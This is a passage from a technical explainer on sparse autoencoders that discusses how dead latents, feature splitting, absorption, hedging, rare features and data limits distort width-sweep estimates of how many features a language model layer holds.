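- AuxK, an auxiliary loss for TopK SAEs, trains the dead latents that come closest to firing to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

All three make the dead-latent count unreliable as a signal. An SAE nearly always leaves some reconstruction error, through noise or because the penalty makes activations too small, and a revived latent can learn to fit part of it. A dictionary wider than $G$ might then have no dead latents.

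The count also measures how far revival has progressed. MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs on GraphCast with AuxK, using widths from 2,048 to 16,384 and $k$ from 16 to 256. Sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their latents, especially at large widths, and some never had 90% of their latents alive. The data needed to reach 90% roughly followed a power law in $k$. Stopping all the runs at the same point would leave more dead latents in the wide dictionaries, as the theory predicts for surplus latents, even if every latent would eventually have revived.

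The share of dead latents depends heavily on the training method, as the two best-known large SAE projects of 2024 show. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2%, 35% and 65% of their latents, respectively, were dead over a sample of ten million tokens. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With AuxK, and with each latent's encoder and decoder weights initialized in parallel directions, only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

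The width at which dead latents become common is a poor estimate of $G$, and a researcher should look instead for the width at which the number of live latents stops growing. In Anthropic's SAEs, dead latents became common between widths of 1 million and 4 million, but the number of live latents rose from about 1.0 million to 2.7 million and then to about 12 million. If dead latents had become common because the SAE had run out of features, the live count could not have more than quadrupled between the last two widths.

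Among later SAEs, those using TopK or BatchTopK usually keep AuxK, while those with an L1 penalty often use no revival method and instead raise the penalty gradually at the start of training. Simon and colleagues' centred start prevents one kind of latent death rather than reviving latents that have already died.

### Deaths in a dictionary that is far too narrow

If a dictionary has fewer latents than there are true features, any dead latents in it falsely suggest that it is too wide. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide a way to test for this in SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with 16,384 planted features. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the true count, because they expect SAEs on language models to have fewer latents than true features too.

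The data are harder than Conjecture's. An average of 34 features are active at a time, and firing probabilities fall from 0.4 to 0.0005 following a power law. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does and at most one child of each parent fires at a time. The generator also adds weaker correlations between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE on 200 million samples, with five random seeds per setting, and counted dead latents over a million samples. Even the rarest feature would fire about 500 times in a million samples, so too small a sample can't explain any of the dead latents.

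The result depended on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | How it controls sparsity | Dead latents with 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations in a batch | Some at an L0 of 15, despite AuxK |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | As BatchTopK, but its first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each also reconstruct the input alone | More than BatchTopK at low L0 |
| JumpReLU | Learns a firing threshold for each latent | Few |
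| Matching Pursuit | Picks latents one at a time, each to fit the error left so far | None in any setting |
| L1 | Penalizes total activation | No trouble if the penalty rises gradually |

The deaths in the first two types contradict the simple reasoning, because three quarters of the features had no latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that training had settled into a poor local solution. When they changed the auxiliary loss of the Matryoshka SAEs so that each group of latents learned from its own reconstruction error, fewer latents died, even though the data and the width had not changed.

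Many of the latents counted as dead still fired occasionally, but too rarely for the window used in training. A shorter window misses rare features, while a very long one counts nearly useless latents as alive.

A lack of dead latents isn't a sign of quality either. The Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best but were poor at recovering the planted features. They have no separate encoder that could leave a latent stuck below zero, so most of their latents may stay active at any width, and the number of live latents might never level off.

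The L1 SAEs passed, which is encouraging because the 2022 signal also came from L1 SAEs. But all the SAEs in the benchmark had 4,096 latents, so it shows only that L1 SAEs can avoid false deaths below $G$. It doesn't show whether their live count would stop near 16,384 in wider dictionaries. Training L1 SAEs with 8,192 to 65,536 latents on the same data would test that.

### Using the live count with the matched count

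The dead-latent count is most credible when every dictionary in the series uses the same architecture, preferably an L1 SAE whose penalty rises gradually and isn't divided by the width, and whose bias starts at the centre of the activations. The researcher should turn off all revival methods and keep the learning rate in the range where every width trains stably. After training, the researcher should count dead latents over at least $3/p$ inputs, where $p$ is the firing rate of the rarest feature the count should include.

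The live count should then level off close to the matched count. If they differ, the difference helps locate the problem:

| Live latents | Matched latents | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Level off | Level off at a similar number | The surplus latents died, as the theory predicts |
| Keep rising | Level off | Surplus latents stay active but differ between runs |
| Level off | Keep rising above the live count | The window is too short for rare features |
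| Level off | Stay far below the live count | Live latents are undertrained or mix features differently in each run |

Checking the dead latents' MCS also helps. If they score at chance level against a wider dictionary, they have probably learned nothing. If many score above 0.9, those latents have learned directions that recur in the wider dictionary, and the window probably didn't include the inputs on which they fire.

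A match between the two counts is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both depend on how many latents die. Dead latents should also lower the mean agreement once the width exceeds $G$. In the idealized example with 512 true features and 1,024 latents, leaving out the dead latents raises the mean from 0.6 to 1.0. Anything else that kills latents, such as a strong penalty or an uncentred start, lowers both counts. Repeating the series with a different learning rate and a somewhat weaker penalty is a better check, since a count that reflects the data should level off at about the same number each time.

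## When latents split, absorb or merge features

The idealized agreement curve treats every latent as either a true feature or noise. SAEs trained on language models also learn latents that are neither. A wide dictionary may spread one feature over several latents or use one latent for a combination of features, and a narrow dictionary may blend features that tend to occur together. These latents come from the data and the loss, not from the random starting weights, so separately trained dictionaries can agree on them.

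### Splitting one direction into several

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three latents in a wider dictionary. One fired on letters, one on digits and one on base64 text that encoded ordinary characters. They called this feature splitting.

A small example shows how splitting affects the estimate. Suppose the data contain 64 perpendicular parent directions, and each parent $p$ comes in four variants, $p + 0.3e$. Each $e$ is a different direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others and to the parents. A variant has length $\sqrt{1.09}$, so

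$$\cos(\text{variant}, \text{parent}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.09}} \approx 0.96, \qquad \cos(\text{variant}, \text{variant}) = \frac{1}{1.09} \approx 0.92$$

Let a dictionary with 64 latents learn the parents and one with 256 latents learn the variants.

| Comparison | Mean MCS | Nearest-neighbour matches above 0.9 | One-to-one matches above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 latents against 256 | 0.96 | 64 | 64 |
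| 256 latents against a wider dictionary with the same variants | 1.00 | 256 | 256 |
| 256 latents against 64 | 0.96 | 256 | 64 |

The usual procedure only compares a dictionary with wider ones, as in the first two rows. The mean is highest at 256 and the matched count rises to 256, so the estimate is 256. We can see the splitting only when we match the 256 latents back to the narrower dictionary. If the wider dictionary had kept the 64 parents and added 192 unrelated features, only 64 of its latents would have a nearest neighbour above 0.9. Here all 256 do, but one-to-one matching can pair only 64 of them.

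The correct count depends on what generated the data. It is 64 if each parent's variants are versions of one feature, 256 if each variant is its own feature, and 320 if the 64 parents and the 256 small differences $e$ are all features that add together. Splitting raises the estimate from 64 to 256, a factor equal to the number of variants per parent. If every variant splits again in a wider dictionary, the matched count may never level off. Merging similar latents before counting doesn't settle the question, because a threshold of 0.7 gives 64 and one of 0.95 gives 256.

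Researchers can test for splitting directly if they have labelled data. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether latents in Gemma Scope tracked the first letter of a word. They scored latents with F1, which is high only if a latent fires on most words starting with that letter and on few others. For the letter L, a classifier using the two best latents scored clearly higher than one using only the best, because one latent fired on a capital L and another on a lowercase l. Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0, so sparsity as well as width affects how finely a dictionary divides a feature.

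### Telling new latents from finer versions of old ones

A rising matched count could mean that wider dictionaries find new features or that they split old ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), introduced SAE stitching to tell these cases apart. The method adds a latent from a wider SAE to a narrower one and measures the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If the error rises, the stitched SAE represents the same information twice, and the new latent can replace the old latents it resembles.

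Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they used the MCS as a shortcut. Latents whose MCS with the narrower dictionary was below 0.7 usually lowered the error when added to it, and those above 0.7 usually raised it. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, they set the cutoff at 0.4.

When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the wider dictionary had no close match in the narrower one, equal to about 86% of the 768 added. One of the 657 fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the narrower SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the wider SAE, so the narrower SAE was missing information on those inputs.

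However, the cutoff can mislabel combinations. A latent that combines three perpendicular features in equal parts has a cosine of only 0.58 with each. It would count as new even if the narrower dictionary already had all three.

### A lower loss without more features

Some latents in wider dictionaries resembled several latents in narrower ones, which splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate another explanation with an example in which every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can instead give each combination of colour and shape its own latent, so a blue square activates only one.

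If the features are perpendicular and equally strong, a combined latent needs about 30% less total activation than two separate latents, the same saving as for surplus latents that represent pairs. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, so the wider dictionary, with its nine combinations, has a lower loss because its sparsity penalty is smaller. However, none of its latents represents any of the six features on its own.

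Each of the six features has an MCS of 0.71 with the combinations. If even wider dictionaries keep the same combinations, the mean agreement rises from 0.71 at width 6 to 1 at width 9, so the estimate is 9 instead of 6. With ten colours and ten shapes, the estimate would be 100 instead of 20. Shi and colleagues similarly warn that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several latents.

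Peng and colleagues give a reason why latents for combinations of features might not replace latents for single features. A person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could invent the word "sidewalktree". To mention a tree on its own, they would then need another word for the missing sidewalk. This vocabulary has two words, as many as "tree" and "sidewalk", but describes a lone tree less directly. Combinations are most useful when a few of them account for most of the data, and less useful when features also occur alone or with many different features.

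To see whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given explanations of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

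The meta-SAE does not establish that the 49,152 latents come from 2,304 features. It explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the researchers chose its width, so it has the same problem as the original SAE. A similar breakdown could arise if the network had a separate Einstein feature whose direction partly aligned with those of related features. Still, many of the meta-SAE's latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which supports the view that the wider dictionary reuses directions already present in a much narrower one.

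### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Feature absorption involves a general feature and a more specific one that never occurs without it. In a Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead and supplied the first-letter information.

We assume the general feature $f_1$ and the specific feature $f_2$ are perpendicular and each have strength 1. The parameter $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the general direction the specific latent has absorbed.

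| Latent | Fires in proportion to | Direction it adds to the output |
|---|---|---|
| General | $(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot x$ | $f_1$ |
| Specific | $f_2 \cdot x$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

When only $f_1$ is present, the general latent fires with strength 1 and the reconstruction is exact. When both are present, the general latent fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the specific one with strength 1. The output is

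$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

so the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. The total activation on such an input is $2 - \delta$, so a sparsity penalty pushes $\delta$ towards 1. At that point the general latent is silent whenever the specific feature is present.

This proof lets the specific latent's direction grow longer as it takes in $f_1$. Conjecture's SAE fixes all directions at length 1, so the specific latent has to fire more strongly to compensate. The total is then

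$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

It still falls steadily, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so absorption still has an advantage, though a smaller one. A TopK SAE also absorbs features, because turning off the general latent frees one of its $k$ places.

If the specific latent has length 1, its cosine with the pure direction $f_2$ is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on planted features in several settings, and $\delta$ can be calculated from the activations they report. The first row of the next table comes from this formula, which matches the directions they found.

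| Setting | General latent when both features are present | Specific latent | $\delta$ | Cosine with $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strengths, $f_2$ never occurs alone | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| The strength of $f_1$ varies | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| $f_2$ occurs without $f_1$ 5% of the time | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The first two specific latents pass a matching threshold of 0.7 but fail one of 0.9. If absorption occurs in only one dictionary, a count at 0.9 excludes these latents, so the estimate is too low. If it occurs to the same degree in both, their latents match exactly, even though their directions are wrong, and the count is unaffected.

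Absorption changed directions much less in Gemma Scope. The latent for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for words starting with S. It could still supply the first letter because it fired about five times as strongly as the general latent usually does. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the language model's confidence in the first letter fell sharply. Switching it off had no significant effect when they first removed the small component it shared with the S direction.

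Most absorbing latents they found had a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15 with the general direction. If a latent has absorbed only that direction, its cosine with the specific direction is still about 0.99, which passes any usual threshold. But a word has many general properties besides its first letter, and a latent that absorbed ten perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.15, would have a cosine of 0.88 with the specific direction.

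### When directions match but activations don't

Absorption can leave a general latent's direction exactly right, so comparing directions won't reveal the inputs where it fails to fire. Suppose a general feature is present on 25% of inputs, and one dictionary's general latent fires on all of those. In another dictionary, specific latents fire instead of the general one on a fifth of those inputs. The two general latents have a cosine of 1, but their activations have a correlation of 0.87. If specific latents fire instead on half of those inputs, the cosine is still 1, but the correlation falls to about 0.65, below a matching threshold of 0.7.

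If the specific features cover every case of the general one, the general feature's latent is no longer needed, and it may die or be replaced by a latent for a later feature. In the example with 64 parents, this would happen if all 320 directions were true features, because a parent never occurs without one of its differences $e$. Counting the 256 variants would then underestimate the number of features by 20%, but it would give four times the true number if only the parents were features. The dictionaries are the same in both cases, so comparing them cannot show whether there are 320 features or 64.

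Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on other language models. It was more frequent in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and at lower L0. In a width sweep at constant L0, general latents may therefore fail to activate where they should most often in the widest dictionaries. The paper's measure of absorption is conservative because it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes its place.

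### Hedging and the rise to the peak

The mean agreement can peak at $G$ only if narrow dictionaries learn something other than the most common features. They would do so because a dictionary with too few latents to represent two correlated features separately can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of one feature into the latent for the other (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*).

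Take a single latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1, where $f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$. Let $q_1$ be the probability that $f_1$ occurs alone and $q_2$ the probability that both occur. If the latent points along $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$ and there is no bias, the squared error is smallest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q_2}{q_1}$$

The latent lies exactly along $f_1$ only if $q_2$ is zero. The first row of the table uses the probabilities from an experiment by Chanin and colleagues. The trained latent in that experiment had about a quarter as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$, and the formula gives 0.24. The other two rows use probabilities for which they plotted the loss and found that its minimum was at a mixture of the two features.

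| $f_1$ alone | Both | Cosine of the latent with $f_1$ | Cosine with the direction of $f_1 + f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.76 | 1.00 |

If a wider dictionary represents $f_1$ and $f_2$ separately, the narrow latent's MCS is its cosine with $f_1$. The mean agreement then rises towards 1 as the width approaches $G$, which is what Conjecture expected. But the rise is small unless the features occur together most of the time. A correlation weaker than this would explain why Conjecture's heatmap showed little sign of a rise below 512 latents.

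Absorption in the wider dictionary can hide the mixture. If the wider dictionary contains $f_1$ and the direction of $f_1 + f_2$, the latent in the last row matches the combined direction almost perfectly, so its MCS is 1.00 instead of 0.76. Neither dictionary then has a latent for $f_2$ alone, and this error does not show up in the agreement curve.

Chanin and colleagues found that when two features were negatively correlated, the latent for the first also included a negative component of the second. A stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent this, although it did prevent mixing when the features were only weakly correlated and could each occur alone. SAEs with a latent for each feature learned these correlated features correctly. The height of the rise therefore depends on the penalty as well as the width.

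One test for hedging in language models adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent's direction included a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component once a new latent represents the feature. The test measures how far the old directions move along the new ones, then subtracts the movement along 64 random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the result was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider SAEs, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. L0 had a much smaller effect than width.

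Both hedging and splitting can produce this movement. Only hedging requires a missing feature, so the movement alone doesn't show that the layer has more than 65,536 features. In the example with four variants, a parent latent that loses one variant to a new latent will shift towards the remaining three. In one of the paper's tests, a new latent for CSS, the code that styles web pages, most affected an old latent for the HTML attribute that links to it. This could be hedging or the start of a split.

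The gradual decline also makes the agreement curve harder to read. If mixing fades over a range from 128 to 65,536 latents, the mean may rise slowly with no clear maximum. Raising the width at a low L0 may not end the mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed with planted features that an L0 that is too low produces mixtures even when every feature could have its own latent. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* treats the two cases as one problem, in which an SAE with too little width or too few active latents reduces its error by combining features.

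A test by Peng and colleagues supports the expected rise. They planted 3,072 features in 1,024 families, each with one parent and two more specific children, and trained TopK SAEs with the correct $k$ of 8. The share of latents with a match in direction in every wider dictionary was 61.5% at width 128 and 91.8% at width 2,048. By activation, more than 91% matched at every width. Narrow latents therefore fired on much the same inputs as their wider counterparts but pointed in somewhat different directions, as hedging predicts. The widest SAE had exactly 3,072 latents and nothing wider to compare it with, so the test doesn't show whether agreement falls beyond the true count.

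In Matryoshka SAEs, the first latents must also reconstruct the input without the rest. This reduces absorption, because the partial reconstruction gets worse if a general latent fails to fire where it should. But each inner group is a narrow SAE, so it hedges more, and switching to this design replaces one distortion of the estimate with another. Chanin and colleagues almost cancelled the two effects in a small example by giving the inner group a quarter of the usual weight, but they also showed that a single weight can't always balance them for every feature.

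### Parent latents that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues argue that the general latents lost to splitting and absorption come back if the dictionary becomes wide enough and is allowed to use enough latents at once. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They raised $k$, the number of latents used per text, from 32 to 128 as the width grew.

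One test used English words that begin with "a". At each dictionary width, it took the latent that best identified these words and measured how many of them the latent fired on, with the words grouped by their first two letters.

| Width | $k$ | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

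At width 2,048, separate latents fired in place of the general latent on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". At width 131,072, the separate latents still existed, but the general latent fired on those words again.

A comparison of directions would have missed the loss. Peng and colleagues wrote each latent in the narrower SAEs as a weighted sum of directions from the widest one. The general latent had a weight of 0.91 on the "a" direction at width 512 and 0.92 at 2,048, so it pointed almost the same way at both widths, even though at 2,048 it had stopped firing on most of the words in three of the four groups. The separate latents at 2,048 had weights of 0.79 to 0.85 on their own directions and about 0.35 on the general one. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so the weights are close to cosines. The separate latents would therefore pass a threshold of 0.7 but fail one of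 0.9, like those in the worked example of absorption and unlike those in Gemma Scope.

Their explanation uses a family of three features, "pet", "cat" and "dog". A dictionary with one latent for the family learns mostly "pet" with some "cat" and "dog". With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent fires on both animals. With three, it can learn each feature separately. Suppose there are 100 such families and a researcher trains dictionaries with 100, 200, 300 and 400 latents. The 400-latent dictionary, like the 300-latent one, contains all 300 features.

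| Width | Mean agreement with wider dictionaries | Matches above 0.7 | Matches above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 200 | 0 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 300 | 300 |

The mean falls before it rises to its peak. If the researcher had stopped at 300 latents, only the two narrower dictionaries would have scores, and the drop from 0.84 to 0.71 would suggest that 100 latents were already enough. The count at 0.7 would not help detect this mistake, because it equals the width throughout.

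The third latent is useful only if feature strengths vary. If "pet" and "cat" always have equal strength, "pet plus cat" reconstructs the input perfectly with one active latent, so separating them wouldn't improve the training objective. If the strengths vary independently, one latent can't fit both, and the SAE needs two active latents for each animal. Peng and colleagues also assume that a specific feature can be stronger than its parent. Full absorption would then require the parent's latent to fire with a negative strength, which a ReLU prevents. The recovery theorem behind their argument assumes that strengths vary, whereas the absorption proof in *A is for Absorption* uses fixed strengths.

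In the original series, $k$ rose with the width, so either could have brought the general latent back. Peng and colleagues therefore trained narrower SAEs with $k$ raised to 128, and the dip disappeared, so the main cause was probably too few active latents. In five of six comparisons, however, raising $k$ also reduced the share of latents with a match in every wider dictionary.

The eight GPT-2 SAEs used for stitching had an average L0 between 35 and 44 at every width, although the widest had 128 times as many latents as the narrowest. This nearly constant L0 may have caused some of the combinations in the wide dictionaries. Repeating the stitching with an L0 that rises with width would test this.

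### What three labelled hierarchies can establish

Peng and colleagues checked the return of general latents on three hierarchies:

- English words, with 26 first letters and 216 two-letter beginnings
- cities, with six continents and 87 countries
- living things, with 499 groups from kingdom down to genus

For each category, the best latent and firing threshold were chosen on one part of the data, and F1 was calculated on the rest. Average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies. The widest dictionaries also had more pairs in which a category and its parent each had its own good latent. This is strong evidence against the idea that wider dictionaries can only become more specific.

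This is weaker evidence about the total number of features. The test checks for a latent for each category on a list, so it doesn't count latents that match no category. A dictionary could contain every parent and child on the list and also thousands of combinations. The researchers chose these hierarchies because the answers are known, and features without a familiar name may behave differently. For cities, no width gave reliable results unless they embedded a question, such as which continent the city is in.

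The results also come from embedding models, not the inner layers of a language model, which Peng and colleagues name as the next thing to test. The widest SAE's directions served as the reference for the narrower SAEs, so its latents look pure by construction, and a wider SAE might split them again. Some independent evidence suggests that its latents overlap less than those of a narrower SAE. The median cosine among latents for beginnings with "a" fell from 0.14 at width 32,768 to 0.01 at 131,072, but $k$ also doubled between those widths.

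Even in their theory, a specific feature has no unique direction. If "cat" never occurs without "pet", one can subtract some of the "pet" direction from "cat" and make the "pet" latent fire more strongly to compensate. The reconstruction doesn't change, and both latents fire on the same inputs as before. Subtracting the full "pet" direction leaves a "cat" latent with a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original. Two SAEs could therefore find the right family of features and still fail to match at a cosine similarity of 0.9, which would make the estimate too low.

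### Checks for a width sweep

These checks use dictionaries that the researcher already has, except for the last, which needs more training:

- One-to-one matching in both directions: run the earlier check for duplicates against narrower dictionaries as well as wider ones. The number of latents that have a close neighbour in the narrower dictionary but no partner of their own shows how much splitting could inflate the estimate.
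- Activation correlation: look for pairs whose directions have a cosine above 0.9 but whose activations have a correlation below 0.7. If one latent in the pair fires on only a subset of the other's inputs, see which latents fire on the rest. When these are more specific latents, absorption is the likely cause.
- Several thresholds: report the matched count at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. A large drop between 0.7 and 0.8 suggests equal mixtures of two features. A large drop between 0.9 and 0.95 could mean close variants or unfinished training.
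- Stitching: add a sample of unmatched latents to the narrower SAE one at a time. If most of them lower the reconstruction error, the growing count reflects information that the narrower SAE lacked.
- A higher $k$: retrain at least the narrow and middle widths with $k$ doubled, and then doubled again. If a dip in the curve disappears or general latents start firing on all their cases, the first sweep allowed too few active latents. If agreement falls at every width instead, $k$ is probably too high.

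A persistent latent must have a match in every wider dictionary, so a general latent that disappears at one middle width doesn't count, even if it reappears at a larger width. A count that requires a match only in the widest dictionary would include it. If that count is much larger than the persistent count, the next step is to find the widths where latents disappeared and raise $k$ there.

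## Rare features and continuous features

The matched count should level off at $G$ once every feature has a latent. It levels off below $G$ if some features are too rare to learn from the training data. It can keep rising past $G$ if one continuous feature, such as the time of year, takes up many latents.

### What the recovery theorem guarantees

A few features of language are common and most are rare. Peng and colleagues proved a theorem, which they call the recovery principle, about what a dictionary with fewer latents than features learns from such data. Number the features from the most to the least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. The tail mass is the total frequency of all features beyond the $m$-th:

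$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_G$$

A dictionary of width $m$ recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

A feature is recovered if some latent points in almost the same direction as the feature and some latent fires on almost the same inputs. The constant $C$ depends on how close the match has to be, but not on $m$ or $G$.

A dictionary could represent the $m$ most common features and ignore the rest, so the lowest possible error is at most about the tail mass. Missing a feature much more common than the whole tail would add more error than this. The theorem therefore requires a dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also requires that the dictionary use as many latents per input as there are active features, that feature strengths vary, and that no feature occur only alongside another. A separate version of the theorem covers hierarchies.

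If frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the tail mass shrinks as $m^{1-\alpha}$. The condition then holds for the first $i$ features up to a constant times

$$m^{1-1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$ this is the square root of the width, so increasing the width from 10,000 latents to a million raises the guarantee only tenfold. With $\alpha$ at or below 1, the tail mass stays large until the width is close to $G$, and the theorem guarantees very little.

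SAEs do much better in simulations than this bound guarantees. Peng and colleagues planted 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with eight active on each input and $\alpha = 1.6$. For a dictionary of 2,048 latents, the formula gives about 17 features, leaving out the unknown constant. In the trained SAE of that width, more than 1,900 latents each fired on nearly the same inputs as a latent in the 4,096-latent SAE. Peng and colleagues suggest that the bound is loose because it has to cover every dictionary with a low enough error, even those very different from an optimal one. Training data were also plentiful, since by a rough calculation even the rarest feature fired about 15,000 times.

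A corollary is that all wider dictionaries share the guaranteed features, so the latents for those features persist. This supports using the matched count, but with a long tail of rare features, the count may still be rising at the largest width that is practical to train. It would then give only a lower bound on $G$. Peng and colleagues found that, on embedding models, wider SAEs had about as many broad latents as narrower ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones.

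Researchers often assume that SAEs learn features strictly in order of frequency. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), for example, treats a 4,096-latent SAE as having learned roughly the 4,096 most frequent of 16,384 planted features. An experiment in *Position* suggests the order is less strict. It planted 800 features in ten groups of 80, drew each input from a single group, and trained SAEs with 80 latents. Each group received latents in proportion to its frequency to the power 1.4. If group $i$ has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, the most common group supplies 34% of the inputs but gets about 38 of the 80 latents, while the rarest gets one or two.

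If the same rule held at 400 latents, the most common group would have about 188 latents for its 80 features. Over 100 of these would be surplus, even though the dictionary has only half as many latents as there are features in total. Agreement could therefore start to fall well before the width reaches $G$.

### When the data run out

The recovery theorem is about the whole distribution, but an SAE trains on a finite sample. Suppose that feature $i$ fires on a fraction $0.1/i$ of inputs and that an SAE needs 1,000 examples of a feature firing to learn it. After $n$ inputs, feature $i$ has fired about $0.1n/i$ times, so the SAE can learn the first $n/10{,}000$ features. The table assumes that $G$ is one million.

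| Width | Matched latents after 10 million inputs | Matched latents after 1 billion inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Both columns level off, one at 1,000 and the other at 100,000, and they would level off at the same values if $G$ were a billion. The estimate then depends on the data as well as the network. Counting dead latents doesn't reveal the error, because latents with nothing to learn from may die at the same point.

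Increasing the data in proportion to the width removes the false plateau, but the matched count still depends on the ratio. With 2,000 inputs per latent, every SAE in this example would learn features for only a fifth of its latents, so the matched count would rise as a fifth of the width until it reached $G$ at five million latents.

Real SAEs don't have a sharp threshold of 1,000 firings. In comparing seeds on Pythia-160M, *Position* also grouped the matched latents by how often they fire. The second column below is the firing rate multiplied by the 500 million training tokens.

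| Firings per million tokens | Approximate firings in training | Latents | Mean similarity across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 50–1,200 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 1,200–27,000 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 27,000–600,000 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 600,000–13 million | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| Above 26,700 | Above 13 million | 33 | 0.96 |

Similarity rises gradually over several orders of magnitude, so a real matched count would probably level off gradually instead of stopping at one width. Rare latents may also agree less for reasons other than a lack of data, such as several rare features having to share one latent.

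The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could test this, because its $G$ is known to be 16,384. Its rarest feature fires about 100,000 times in the recommended 200 million training samples. Training a series of SAEs on only 200,000 samples would reduce that to about 100 firings and show whether a lack of data alone pushes the estimate below 16,384.

### More data at a fixed width

The direct check for a data limit is to keep the width fixed, train on more data and see whether the matched count rises. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, did something close to this. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and matched each to a reference SAE of the same width trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of latents in Gemma-2-2B SAEs that passed the encoder-and-decoder test that Paulo and Belrose used:

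| Training vectors | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 million vectors, reconstruction was very close to the reference's, but the matched count was still rising steeply at 50 million.

Two details make these percentages hard to interpret. The paper describes the number of training steps as fixed but also says that each vector was used once, which would give the smaller runs far fewer steps. Training length may therefore explain part of the rise. In two of the paper's three example matched pairs, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably shared starting weights, which would inflate the agreement.

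Ghosh and colleagues also proved that two dictionaries must come to agree as the amount of data grows, if two conditions hold. Training has to approach the lowest possible loss, and all solutions with that loss must contain the same directions, apart from their order. Continuous features can violate the second condition, because many sets of directions may represent them equally well.

### How latents tile a circle

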